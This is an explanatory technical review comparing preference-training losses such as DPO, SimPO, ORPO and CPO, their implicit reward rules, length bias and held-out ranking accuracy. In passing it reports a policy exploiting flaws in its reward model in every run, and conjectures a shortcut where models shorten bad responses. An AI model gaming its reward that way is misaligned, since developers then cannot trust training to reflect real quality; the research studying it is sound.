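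When raters disagree, the margin can also widen the reward gap at which training settles, by at most γ, but it never reverses the gap. If 80% of raters prefer one response and the policy can fit any probabilities, the gap settles at log 4, or 1.39, without a margin and at 2.15 with γ = 1. For a 99% preference, the same margin increases the gap from 4.60 to 5.59, and for an even split the gap stays at zero.

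One reason Meng and colleagues give for this design is that text generation doesn't use the reference model, so training should reward the quantity that guides generation, which they take to be approximately the average log-likelihood. In their DPO-trained model, almost half of the training pairs that the DPO reward ordered correctly had the opposite order by average log-likelihood.

Beam search, which extends several candidate answers in parallel and keeps the best, commonly ranks them by average log-likelihood. But in ordinary sampling, a model picks one token at a time and produces a given response with probability e^S, so the sum S determines how often that response appears. The argument therefore supports using the policy's likelihood instead of a ratio, but it doesn't settle whether to divide by length.

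The other reason is length bias. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and both have an average log-likelihood of −1, so the sums are −300 and −200. If the rejected response's average stays at −1, the preferred response's average must rise above −0.67 for its sum to be higher. This means raising its geometric mean token probability from 0.37 to more than 0.51. If the shorter response were the preferred one, the loss would be close to zero from the start and the model would learn almost nothing from the pair. Meng and colleagues argue that a summed reward forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long sequences, which increases the risk of degenerate text. On held-out data, the rank correlation between average log-likelihood and length was 0.82 for a model trained on the summed reward, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The SimPO figure was close to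 that of the model before preference training.

A correlation of 0.34 is still positive. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation: the later tokens of a coherent text are easier to predict because the model has more context. In its experiments on UltraFeedback, average log-likelihood rose with length for the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For example, if the first 20 tokens of an answer have an average log-likelihood of −1.5 and the next 20 average −0.8, the additional tokens raise the answer's average from −1.5 to −1.15 but lower its sum from −30 to −46. Unlike the sum, the average therefore tends to favour the longer of two otherwise similar answers.

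Gupta and colleagues infer that a model can reduce a length-normalised loss by shortening bad responses instead of learning why they are bad. This inference rests on a pattern that they conjecture holds for some coherent responses. In a single run on a fixed dataset, the loss can't shorten the rejected responses because they are already written. There is more opportunity for this shortcut in iterative training, where the policy generates new pairs.

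Dropping the reference model also removes the only term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the policy stayed reasonably close anyway. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the general robustness of large models, but acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. SimPO cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation, though DPO could match the memory saving by computing the reference log-probabilities separately.

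### SLiC-HF, RRHF and CPO

SimPO's reward was not new. Three earlier losses also score responses by the policy's own likelihood, and each adds a supervised term, which is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a good answer. For a single pair they are:

- SLiC-HF: max(0, δ − S_w + S_l) − λ log π_θ(y_target|x)
- RRHF: max(0, a_l − a_w) − S_w
- CPO: −log σ(βS_w − βS_l) − S_w

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) applied Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback (SLiC-HF) to summaries of Reddit posts. The first term of the loss is a hinge that falls linearly as the preferred summary's log-probability rises relative to the rejected one's, and stays at zero once the gap reaches δ. They set δ to 1, so a pair stops contributing to this term when the preferred summary is about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. The target in the supervised term is either a human-written summary or the best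 of the model's own samples.

When Zhao, Joshi and colleagues trained directly on the human preference pairs, the model's summaries kept getting longer. Summaries from the checkpoint they selected averaged 41 words, up from 24 before this training. The length bias of a summed reward is one possible cause. They suspect another, that the summaries in those pairs had been written by other models. Training on pairs sampled from their own model converged, but still at about 38 words, so the source of the pairs explains the failure to converge better than it explains the extra length.

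Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF* (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback), scored responses by average log-likelihood a year before SimPO. Their loss compares any number of responses to one prompt and adds a hinge term for every pair in the wrong order. The hinge has no margin, so a pair adds nothing to the loss once its order is right, however small the difference in score. The supervised term applies to the best response in the set. They also state that the trained model can serve as a reward model, with average log-likelihood as its score.

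Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) introduced CPO for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used two automatic judges to score three translations of each sentence, from GPT-4, their own model and a human translator, and paired the best with the worst. Length bias is a smaller problem here because two translations of one sentence usually have similar lengths. In open-ended chat, one answer may be several times as long as another, so CPO's summed reward depends much more on length.

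The supervised terms aren't part of the score, but they make the trained model's likelihoods reflect imitation of good answers as well as comparison with bad ones. SimPO's loss, like those of DPO and IPO, depends only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and Meng and colleagues saw the likelihood of preferred responses fall as they raised γ. A supervised term counteracts this by directly encouraging a high likelihood for the preferred response.

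### ORPO and the log-odds

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) designed ORPO to combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. They first fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred replies in Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and the log-probability of the rejected replies rose as well. Fine-tuning teaches a model the general manner of a dialogue, which good and bad replies share, and nothing in the loss penalises the bad ones, so ORPO adds a penalty for them.

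Define the log-odds reward as o = log(P/(1 − P)). The loss is

L_ORPO = −a_w − λ log σ(o_w − o_l)

The first term is the supervised loss, averaged over tokens, and λ weights the preference term. P is a per-token average, not the probability of the whole response, so odds of k don't mean that the model is k times more likely to produce the response than not, although Hong and colleagues explain them that way. For example, a 40-token response with P = 0.5 has odds of 1, but the chance of sampling it is about one in a trillion.

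The preference term does have an exact reading in terms of coins. Writing out the sigmoid gives

σ(o_w − o_l) = P_w(1 − P_l) / (P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w))

The probability that ORPO raises can be described with two coins, which land heads with probabilities P_w and P_l. It is the chance that the first coin landed heads, given that exactly one of them did.

Minus the logarithm of the numerator is −a_w − log(1 − P_l), so the preference term already contains the supervised loss, −a_w. Gorbatovski and colleagues point this out and suspect that the separate supervised term is redundant. A related loss, Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), keeps only this numerator part in its preference term. ASFT is therefore pointwise, meaning that it pushes P_w up and P_l down independently.

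Hong and colleagues use odds instead of a ratio of probabilities because, they argue, a ratio of probabilities would suppress rejected responses too strongly during fine-tuning. If P_w is 0.6 and P_l is 0.4, the log of their ratio is 0.41, but the difference in log-odds is 0.81, so the odds version reaches a given loss with a smaller gap between the two probabilities. They illustrated this with pairs of probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. But the advantage nearly vanishes when both probabilities are small. For 0.05 and 0.03, the two figures are 0.51 and 0.53.

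This is because the slope of the log-odds with respect to the average log-likelihood is 1/(1 − P), which is 1.1 at P = 0.1, 2 at P = 0.5 and 10 at P = 0.9. The factor grows with the likelihood, although Hong and colleagues describe it as strengthening the gradient when the likelihood is low. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) uses the same slope to show that, for small gaps, ORPO's preference term is close to the SimPO loss without a margin, with β replaced by 1/(1 − P_l). Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5, which corresponds to a P_l between 0.5 and 0.6.

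The published values of λ were small: 0.1 for Mistral-7B, 0.2 for Llama-2-7B and 0.25 for the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2. If λ = 0.1 and both responses in a pair have P = 0.4, the gradient raises a_w with a weight of 1.08, including 1.00 from the supervised term, and lowers a_l with a weight of 0.08. With this setting, ORPO is mostly supervised fine-tuning with a light penalty on the rejected response, which fits Hong and colleagues' view that a minor penalty is enough. When they set λ to 1 on the 350-million-parameter model, the likelihood of rejected responses fell, while that of preferred responses rose about as much as in supervised fine-tuning alone.

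### SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model

A reference-free loss can be read as DPO with a reference model that gives every response the same probability. The two reference terms in the DPO loss then cancel, leaving the policy's summed log-likelihood. Xu and colleagues derived CPO this way.

They also prove that the resulting loss is an upper bound, up to a constant, on a DPO loss, so lowering it helps to lower the DPO loss. But the reference model in that DPO loss is an ideal policy that exactly matches the distribution of preferred responses. The proof doesn't show that CPO approximates DPO with its usual reference model, which is the policy before training.

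"Uniform" can also mean that the reference picks every token at random from the vocabulary. With V tokens in the vocabulary, a response of n tokens then has the log-probability −n log V, and the two kinds of log-ratio become

- summed: S + n log V
- per token: a + log V

For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, log V is about 11.8. The summed version adds this amount to a response's score for every extra token, so it would nearly always favour the longer response. In the per-token version, log V is the same for every response and cancels. SimPO without its margin is therefore length-normalised DPO with a reference model that gives every token equal probability.

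The margin γ fits this reading less well. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) states a theorem in which γ is β times the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses under a uniform distribution. This difference is zero if the distribution is uniform over responses. If it is uniform over tokens, the difference depends on the responses' lengths, but it becomes zero after length normalisation. Wu and colleagues reply that the two responses differ because a reward model has selected one of them as the winner. However, a reference that reflects this selection must depend on which response won, so it is no longer uniform.

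Zhao, Winata and colleagues state the assumption more explicitly. They posit a hypothetical good policy under which the average log-probability per token of every preferred response in the dataset exceeds that of its rejected counterpart by the same margin. Using this policy as the reference in length-normalised DPO gives SimPO, including its margin. Such a policy can't exist for every dataset. If, for the same prompt, A is preferred to B, B to C and A to C, the difference between A and C would have to equal both one margin and two. This conflict doesn't arise when each prompt has only one pair.

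Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, reach the reference-free reward from a reinforcement-learning objective. The policy maximises E[r(x, y)] + αH(π), where the entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The steps that gave the DPO reward now give

r(x, y) = α log π_opt(y|x) + α log Z(x)

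and log Z(x) cancels within a pair as before. Up to a constant, entropy is minus the KL divergence from a distribution that is uniform over responses, so this is the uniform-reference reading again.

The derivation gives the summed log-likelihood, which is CPO's reward. Çağatan and Akgün state that SimPO's length normalisation and margin are practical additions that don't follow from it. Dividing by n breaks this derivation, as it does DPO's. The log-odds reward is even further from such a derivation. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that, unlike the log-ratio, it doesn't come directly from a reinforcement-learning objective, and they include it in their comparison because it has worked in practice.

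A derivation doesn't guarantee good results either. Çağatan and Akgün also optimised the entropy objective directly, training Pythia models on Reddit summaries with a separate reward model and a length-normalised entropy term. At 2.8 billion parameters, the policy exploited flaws in the reward model in every run and failed to beat the fine-tuned starting model, even at low learning rates. Training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a higher learning rate. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at a low learning rate, but it did about as well with no entropy term. They ran each setting only once. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO avoids the problem because it trains on a fixed dataset, so the policy can't search for responses that exploit the reward.

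### Prior likelihood and the effect of training

The two families of reward are linked by an identity:

log π_θ(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + ρ

The policy's log-likelihood equals the reference model's log-likelihood plus the log-ratio. Dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives the same relation per token. A reference-free score therefore combines how likely the response was before preference training with how much that training changed that likelihood, while the log-ratio measures only the change.

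Before the first training step, every log-ratio is zero, so every pair is tied, whereas the average log-likelihood already ranks the pairs, correctly or not. If a SimPO-trained model orders 65% of held-out pairs correctly and its starting model ordered 55% correctly by the same score, preference training has added 10 points, not the 15 points by which the trained model exceeds chance.

The prior likelihood helps only to the extent that it reflects quality. A pretrained model tends to assign higher likelihood to fluent, accurate text than to garbled text, which is useful for judging answers. It also assigns higher likelihood to stock phrases than to unusual wording, which often has nothing to do with quality. Wu and colleagues plotted the difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for preferred and rejected responses during training. The difference fluctuated at random, and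 they conclude that the reference model does little to distinguish the two. In data like theirs, the prior likelihood adds mostly noise to a score computed directly from the policy's likelihood.

SimPO training partly corrects for this noise, because the noise enters the loss. The algebra in *AlphaPO* (2025) shows that adding a reference model to SimPO is the same as giving each pair its own margin, equal to γ plus β times the reference model's lead for the preferred response, measured in log-probability per token. The policy then has to improve on the reference model's lead, whereas in standard SimPO it only has to reach a fixed lead, and any lead it starts with counts toward that target.

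SimPO and DPO differ from the first training step. Suppose β = 2 and γ = 1, and the starting model favours the preferred response by 0.25 per token in one pair and the rejected response by the same amount in another. SimPO gives the first pair a weight of 0.62 and the second a weight of 0.82, while DPO gives both 0.5. SimPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the starting model ranked in the wrong order, so its changes to the policy depend on the starting model's likelihoods even though its formula contains no reference model.

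Zhao, Winata and colleagues subtract a fraction of the reference model's average log-likelihood from the policy's. A fraction of 0 gives SimPO's score, a fraction of 1 gives the per-token log-ratio, and values in between give intermediate scores.

### Scoring rules that always agree

Anyone can compute any of these scores from a trained model, whichever loss it was trained with, but the log-ratios also require the reference model. Ranking accuracy and best-of-N selection depend only on the order of the scores, so many of the differences between the losses don't matter for these uses.

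The constant β, KTO's reference point z₀ and SimPO's γ can affect which response in a pair scores higher only by changing what the model learns. β multiplies both scores by the same positive number, and z₀ lowers both by the same amount. γ is applied according to which response is labeled as preferred, so it can't be part of the score when the label is unknown.

Ranking responses by log-odds also gives the same order as ranking them by average log-likelihood a, because the slope of the log-odds with respect to a is 1/(1 − P), which is always positive. The scoring rules of ORPO and SimPO therefore agree on every pair when applied to the same model. An ORPO-trained model and a SimPO-trained model can still disagree, but only because training gave them different weights.

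Four distinct rules remain:

| | Summed over tokens | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| With the reference model | ρ | ρ/n |
| Without the reference model | S | a |

If two responses have the same number of tokens, the two columns agree. If the reference model gives both responses the same summed log-probability, ρ and S agree. If it gives them the same average log-probability, ρ/n and a agree.

For responses of different lengths, S and a disagree only when the longer response has the higher average and the lower sum. If the shorter response has the higher average, it also has the higher sum, because both sums are negative. Log-ratios, by contrast, can be positive or negative. If one response has gained probability and the other has lost it, both log-ratio rules rank the first higher. If both have gained, the rules disagree when the longer response has the larger total gain but the smaller gain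 per token.

The likelihood and log-ratio rules rank two responses differently when the reference model assigns a higher log-probability to the response that training raised less, and this gap is larger than the difference training made. The reference model's log-probabilities for two whole responses often differ by tens of points, while preference training may move the log-probabilities by only a few. This accounts for the mismatch that Chen and colleagues saw between DPO's reward and the raw probabilities.

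Some losses fall outside the four rules. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) modifies SimPO to average only over tokens whose probability is below the average for their response, on the grounds that predictable tokens carry little information about quality. Suppose one four-token response has log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −3.7, and another has −1.2, −1.2, −1.0 and −1.0. The first scores higher under SimPO, with an average of −1.0 against −1.1, but the second scores higher under ConfPO, with −1.2 against −3.7.

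### One model, two responses, opposite verdicts

This example uses a single trained model, its reference model and two responses to the same prompt. Response A has 40 tokens and response B has 20.

| | Response A | Response B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | −40 | −25 | |
| Policy log-probability (S) | −36 | −22 | B |
| Summed log-ratio (ρ) | 4 | 3 | A |
| Per-token log-ratio (ρ/n) | 0.10 | 0.15 | B |
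| Average log-likelihood (a) | −0.90 | −1.10 | A |
| Log-odds (o) | −0.38 | −0.70 | A |

Preference training made both responses more probable. A has the higher summed log-ratio, but B has the higher per-token log-ratio. A's tokens are more predictable on average, so its average log-likelihood is higher than B's, but its summed log-likelihood is lower because it has twice as many tokens. If annotators preferred A, the DPO and SimPO rules rank this pair correctly, while length-normalised DPO and CPO rank it incorrectly.

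The identity shows why the per-token rules disagree. A's average of −0.90 is −1.00 from the reference model plus 0.10 from training, and B's −1.10 is −1.25 plus 0.15. Training raised B's average by 0.05 more than A's, but A's average under the reference model was already 0.25 higher. On the intermediate scale of Zhao, Winata and colleagues, A scores higher if the score subtracts less than 80% of the reference model's average, and B scores higher if it subtracts more.

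The summed log-ratio and the average log-likelihood both pick A here, but for unrelated reasons, and they can disagree on another pair. Suppose C and D have 20 tokens each, and training raises C's total log-probability from −30 to −26 and D's from −20 to −19. Both log-ratio rules pick C because it gained 4 and D gained only 1, while both likelihood rules pick D because it is still far more probable. Each pair of the four rules disagrees on at least one of these two examples.

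The example also shows that a response with a higher average log-probability per token can be much less likely to be sampled. SimPO's rule prefers A, but the model is e^14 (about 1.2 million) times more likely to produce exactly B. This doesn't mean the model usually writes short answers, since there are vastly more possible 40-token responses than 20-token ones.

The table below gives each method's loss for one pair and shows whether A or B scores higher under its scoring rule. The KTO row gives the loss for a split pair. Some later work applies the SLiC-HF hinge to log-ratios, and that version would belong in the first group of rows.

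| Method | Loss for one pair | Scoring rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βρ_w − βρ_l) | Summed log-ratio | A |
| IPO | (ρ_w − ρ_l − 1/(2τ))² | Summed log-ratio | A |
| KTO | λ_D(1 − σ(β(ρ_w − z₀))) + λ_U σ(β(ρ_l − z₀)) | Summed log-ratio | A |
| Length-normalised DPO | −log σ(βρ_w/n_w − βρ_l/n_l) | Per-token log-ratio | B |
| SimPO | −log σ(βa_w − βa_l − γ) | Average log-likelihood | A |
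| RRHF | max(0, a_l − a_w) − S_w | Average log-likelihood | A |
| ORPO | −a_w − λ log σ(o_w − o_l) | Log-odds (same order as average log-likelihood) | A |
| CPO | −log σ(βS_w − βS_l) − S_w | Summed log-likelihood | B |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, δ − S_w + S_l) − λ log π_θ(y_target given x) | Summed log-likelihood | B |

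## Held-out accuracy in controlled training runs

When two scoring rules order a pair of responses differently, only one can match the annotators' label. Determining which one does requires experiments rather than algebra, and the models compared must share a starting point and training data. Researchers have published few such comparisons, and nearly all of them include DPO.

### SimPO and DPO on UltraFeedback

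Meng and colleagues compared SimPO's reward with DPO's on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat prompts and answers with preference labels from GPT-4. In the setup they used for most of their analysis, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on ordinary conversations, then trained one copy with each loss on the same preference pairs. SimPO's reward had consistently higher ranking accuracy on held-out pairs. They take this as a sign that SimPO's reward generalises better and that the better reward leads to better answers.

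However, they scored each model by its own rule, so the result mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of the scoring rule. Separating the two would take four measurements on the same held-out pairs:

| | Scored by log-ratio | Scored by average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with DPO | Lower accuracy | Training pairs only |
| Trained with SimPO | Not reported | Higher accuracy |

As mentioned earlier, when SimPO's rule was applied to the DPO-trained model, the average log-likelihood reversed almost half of the training pairs that the DPO reward ordered correctly. If, for example, the DPO reward orders 90% of training pairs correctly and the average log-likelihood reverses 45% of those, then the average log-likelihood gets at least 40% of all pairs wrong. Its accuracy would be below 60%, even though the weights are the same.

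Scoring the SimPO-trained model by its log-ratio would show how much of the advantage comes from the loss. If that score also beat DPO's, SimPO's loss would account for at least part of the advantage. The starting model's accuracy matters too, because SimPO's reward, unlike DPO's, already ranks pairs before training. SimPO also had a small tuning advantage, since Meng and colleagues tried twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO and three values of β for DPO.

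Changing only the rule can shift accuracy substantially, as the length correction did for the four released chat models that Chen and colleagues tested.

In theory, a DPO-trained model should do well under either likelihood rule. With an 80% preference and β = 0.1, the log-ratio gap at DPO's optimum is about 14, which is enough to reverse the ranking even when the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is higher by almost that much. Chen and colleagues used a dataset that records how the raters split to calculate the accuracy each model would reach at this optimum. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, the median over a range of β was 99% by summed log-likelihood and 98% by average log-likelihood, but the actual model reached only 42% and 54%. Much of the disagreement between DPO's reward and the likelihoods therefore comes from training that ends far from the optimum.

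### Length and the two rewards

Meng and colleagues also trained a version of SimPO that uses the summed log-likelihood, which is a cleaner comparison because the rest of the loss stays the same. When the preferred response was shorter than the rejected one, the summed version gave it the lower reward. Standard SimPO gave the preferred response the higher reward whatever the difference in length. These results come from training pairs, so they don't show how well either version generalised.

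The correlations with length, 0.82 for the summed version, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, were all measured using average log-likelihood, which is not DPO's reward. The 0.59 is a reason to avoid scoring a DPO-trained model by SimPO's rule, but it doesn't show whether DPO's reward, the log-ratio, favours long answers. The correlations are also a poor guide to how much the models write. In the Mistral setup, SimPO's answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark were 26% longer than DPO's, despite SimPO's weaker correlation.

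Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how the log-ratio depends on length. They sampled answers from DPO-trained models on held-out prompts and fitted a straight line to the log-ratio as a function of length. Length explained more of the variation in the log-ratio for a 1-billion-parameter model than for models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and more when training kept the policy close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference model, relies on simple features such as length.

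### IPO, KTO and ORPO

The same study is the best available source on IPO's accuracy. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC-HF that applies its hinge to log-ratios, with seven values of β for each. All three losses have the same scoring rule, so a difference in accuracy between models of the same size would come from the loss and its settings. SimPO and DPO have different scoring rules, so a difference in accuracy between them could also come from the scoring rule.

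Rafailov and colleagues plot each run's accuracy against its win rate but do not rank the losses by accuracy. The only pattern they describe is that larger IPO models fit the preference data better. They ran each configuration only once, and the accuracies may not come from held-out pairs, because the caption calls the plotted quantities training statistics. The study therefore gives no single accuracy figure for IPO to compare with DPO's.

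No accuracy figures from matched training appear to be available for KTO or ORPO. Meng and colleagues trained both from the same starting models as SimPO and DPO, but compared accuracy only for SimPO and DPO. Scoring the KTO and ORPO models on the same held-out pairs would fill most of the gap with little extra work. SimPO's accuracy can't substitute for ORPO's, even though the two use the same scoring rule, because their losses produce different model weights.

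The missing numbers cannot be derived from the theory either, because it does not determine the rewards of unseen responses. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and a dataset of two contradictory preferences, y₁ over y₂ and y₂ over y₁. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss. This includes a policy that splits its probability between y₁ and y₂, and one that puts nearly all of it on y₃, which is not in the dataset.

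### DPO's reward and an ordinary reward model

Several researchers have compared DPO's reward with an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The ordinary reward model had higher accuracy in 52% of the comparisons on the training dataset's held-out pairs and in more than 90% of those on the other datasets. Lin and colleagues report that DPO's reward had a mean drop in accuracy of 3% across five kinds of distribution shift, and a maximum drop of 7%.

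New datasets differ from old ones in both prompts and answers, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately with Gemma-2B. They changed only the answers by keeping UltraFeedback's prompts and having Llama-3-8B models write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. DPO's reward was less accurate than the ordinary reward model in both cases.

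The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is evidence against one possible explanation, that a DPO-trained model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The model in that experiment recognised correct cycles almost perfectly but could not write any. Razin and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how a single training step changes the reward of a response not used in that step.

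### How one training step affects other wording

A language model turns the text so far into a long vector, called its hidden representation, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the vector h for the whole prompt and response. Razin and colleagues simplify the problem by holding the hidden representations fixed and training only the final layer. One step on the pair (y_w, y_l) then changes the reward of a new response y by

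η · g · h(y) · (h(y_w) − h(y_l))

Here η is the learning rate, g is the pair's positive weight in the gradient, and h(y) · (…) is a dot product, which measures how much two vectors point the same way. The reward of y rises if its vector is closer in this sense to that of the preferred response. The formula uses only the vector of y, not its words, so the reward of a paraphrase with a similar vector rises too.

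DPO's reward comes from token probabilities, and its update is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from the training response. Each term is the similarity of the two tokens' contexts multiplied by a coefficient:

c = (1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0) − p(new token in the training context) − p(training token in the new context) + m

The last quantity, m, is the probability that two tokens, one sampled from each context, match. Terms for the preferred response have a plus sign, and terms for the rejected response have a minus sign. c is positive when the tokens are identical but can be negative when they differ. It is most negative when each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as is often the case with synonyms.

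Suppose a model must answer in one word, and the possible words are "yes", "certainly", "no" and "nope". The training pair prefers "yes" to "no", and the test uses the same prompt. The table gives each word's change in reward, leaving out a positive factor common to all four:

| Word | Probability before the step | From raising "yes" | From lowering "no" | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
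| certainly | 0.2 | −0.36 | 0.06 | −0.30 |
| no | 0.2 | −0.36 | −0.94 | −1.30 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.26 | −0.04 | −0.30 |

The reward of "certainly" falls although it means the same as "yes", because the four probabilities must add up to one. It falls by exactly as much as the reward of "nope", so the model has not learned which of the two is better. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that if responses are one token long and neither token in a test pair appeared in training, their DPO rewards stay tied however long training continues. This gives an accuracy of 50% on such pairs. An ordinary reward model can rank such a pair correctly if the hidden representations separate good answers from bad ones.

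Real training also changes the hidden representations, so Razin and colleagues tested the prediction by training all the parameters of four small language models. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers agreed, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". With the original wording, the ordinary reward models and DPO's reward both ranked every test pair correctly. With new wording, the ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but DPO's reward ranked only about 2% correctly.

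An accuracy of 2% is far below chance, so the reward must depend on a learned feature that favors the wrong answers. That feature may be the word "My". The reworded agreeing answers all begin with "My response would be", and in the training data only rejected answers began with "My". Training had therefore lowered the reward for the first word of every answer that should have won. This fits the claim that DPO's reward depends on particular tokens, but the accuracy might have been closer to 50% with other paraphrases.

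### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The larger experiment used six instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. Razin and colleagues trained each one both as an ordinary reward model and with DPO's loss, using either 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect maths solutions. Both types of model exceeded 99% accuracy on their training data. For testing, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test answers and translated them into French and Spanish. The other test pairs came from RewardMATH and from the maths and code parts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

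The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over the six models and three random seeds:

| Test pairs | Ordinary, trained on chat | DPO reward, trained on chat | Ordinary, trained on mathematics | DPO reward, trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
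| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The most striking result came from the models trained on mathematics. The ordinary reward models and DPO's reward both ranked 97% of new RewardMATH pairs correctly. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the ordinary reward models were about 99% accurate, while DPO's reward fell almost to chance. Razin and colleagues treat the switch from RewardMATH to RewardBench as a change of wording within the same subject, and the result is strong evidence for their account.

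The chat results support it less clearly. Razin and colleagues conclude that DPO's reward is less robust to new wording because it is less accurate on the paraphrases and translations. But it already trailed by more than 10 points on the original test answers. Under paraphrase, accuracy fell by between 6 and 7 points for both types. Under translation into French, it fell by 11 points for the ordinary reward models and only 3 for DPO's reward. However, DPO's reward started closer to chance, so it had less accuracy to lose. As a share of the initial margin above 50%, it lost more than the ordinary reward models under paraphrase (46% against 26%) but still less under translation.

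Razin and colleagues also apply their explanation to the original test answers. These resemble the training answers in subject and structure but use different words, so a reward that depends on particular tokens should do worse on them too. However, Lin and colleagues found the two types about equal on ordinary held-out pairs. Training on only 2,000 pairs may explain part of the difference, because it left much of the wording in the test answers unseen. Each test set held only 200 pairs, so differences of a few points, such as the one in French, could change with another sample.

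The results were different when the test subject differed from the training subject. After training on chat, DPO's reward was 22 points more accurate than the ordinary reward model on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and 8 points more accurate on code, with no difference on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, it was 14 points more accurate on code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage. Lin and colleagues found the ordinary reward model better on nearly every new dataset, but those datasets covered chat, question answering and summaries, with no separate tests of mathematics or code.

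The weakness seems to come from scoring the tokens of the response rather than from using probabilities. Razin and colleagues also trained models to judge whether an answer was correct and used the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward. This reward was 71.4% accurate on UltraFeedback and 66.7% accurate on the paraphrases. After training on mathematics, it was 91.8% accurate on the RewardBench mathematics pairs, compared with 51.5% for DPO's reward.

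### Rewards without a reference model

These results all concern the log-ratio reward, but most of the argument also applies to the policy's own likelihood. The reference model is frozen, so subtracting its log-probability changes the reward's value but not its gradient. Razin and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the summed log-likelihood as the reward. Like the log-ratio reward, the log-likelihood reward was less robust to new wording than an ordinary reward model, and comparable or better on new subjects.

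SimPO's division by length doesn't remove the mechanism either. The update for its reward contains the same token-by-token coefficients, but the terms for each training response are divided by its length, and the whole sum is divided by the length of the new response. These divisors are positive, so a coefficient that lowers the reward of a synonym still lowers it. They do change the balance between the preferred and rejected responses when their lengths differ.

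The log-ratio and SimPO's rule give unseen tokens different default rankings. In the one-token case, training never alters the difference in log-probability between two unseen tokens. Under the log-ratio, the two tokens start with equal rewards, so they stay tied. Under SimPO's rule, the difference in reward stays at the value the starting model gave it. If the starting model gave "certainly" a higher probability than "nope", SimPO would rank that pair correctly even though training had no effect on the ranking. Accuracy on such pairs would equal the starting model's, which could be above or below 50%. The result does not carry over exactly to ORPO, because its supervised term also pushes unseen tokens down, by amounts that depend on their probabilities and not on their meaning.

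Razin and colleagues did not test a length-normalised reward, so for SimPO this is a prediction from the algebra. A direct test would be to paraphrase the held-out UltraFeedback answers and score the SimPO-trained model and its starting model on the paraphrases.

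## Reward-model benchmarks run on released models

A controlled comparison needs a new training run for every loss. Benchmarks instead score models that developers have already released. But most of these models differ in starting point, data and settings as well as in loss, so a difference in score rarely has a single cause. The Archangel models are an exception because their developers trained matching KTO and DPO versions on the same data.

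### How RewardBench scores a preference-trained model

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models. Its four core sections contain 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A fifth section reuses test data from older preference datasets.

| Section | Pairs | Typical contrast |
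|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong model's answer and a weaker model's answer |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A correct answer and a polished answer to a slightly different question |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal and a harmful answer, or a helpful answer and a needless refusal |
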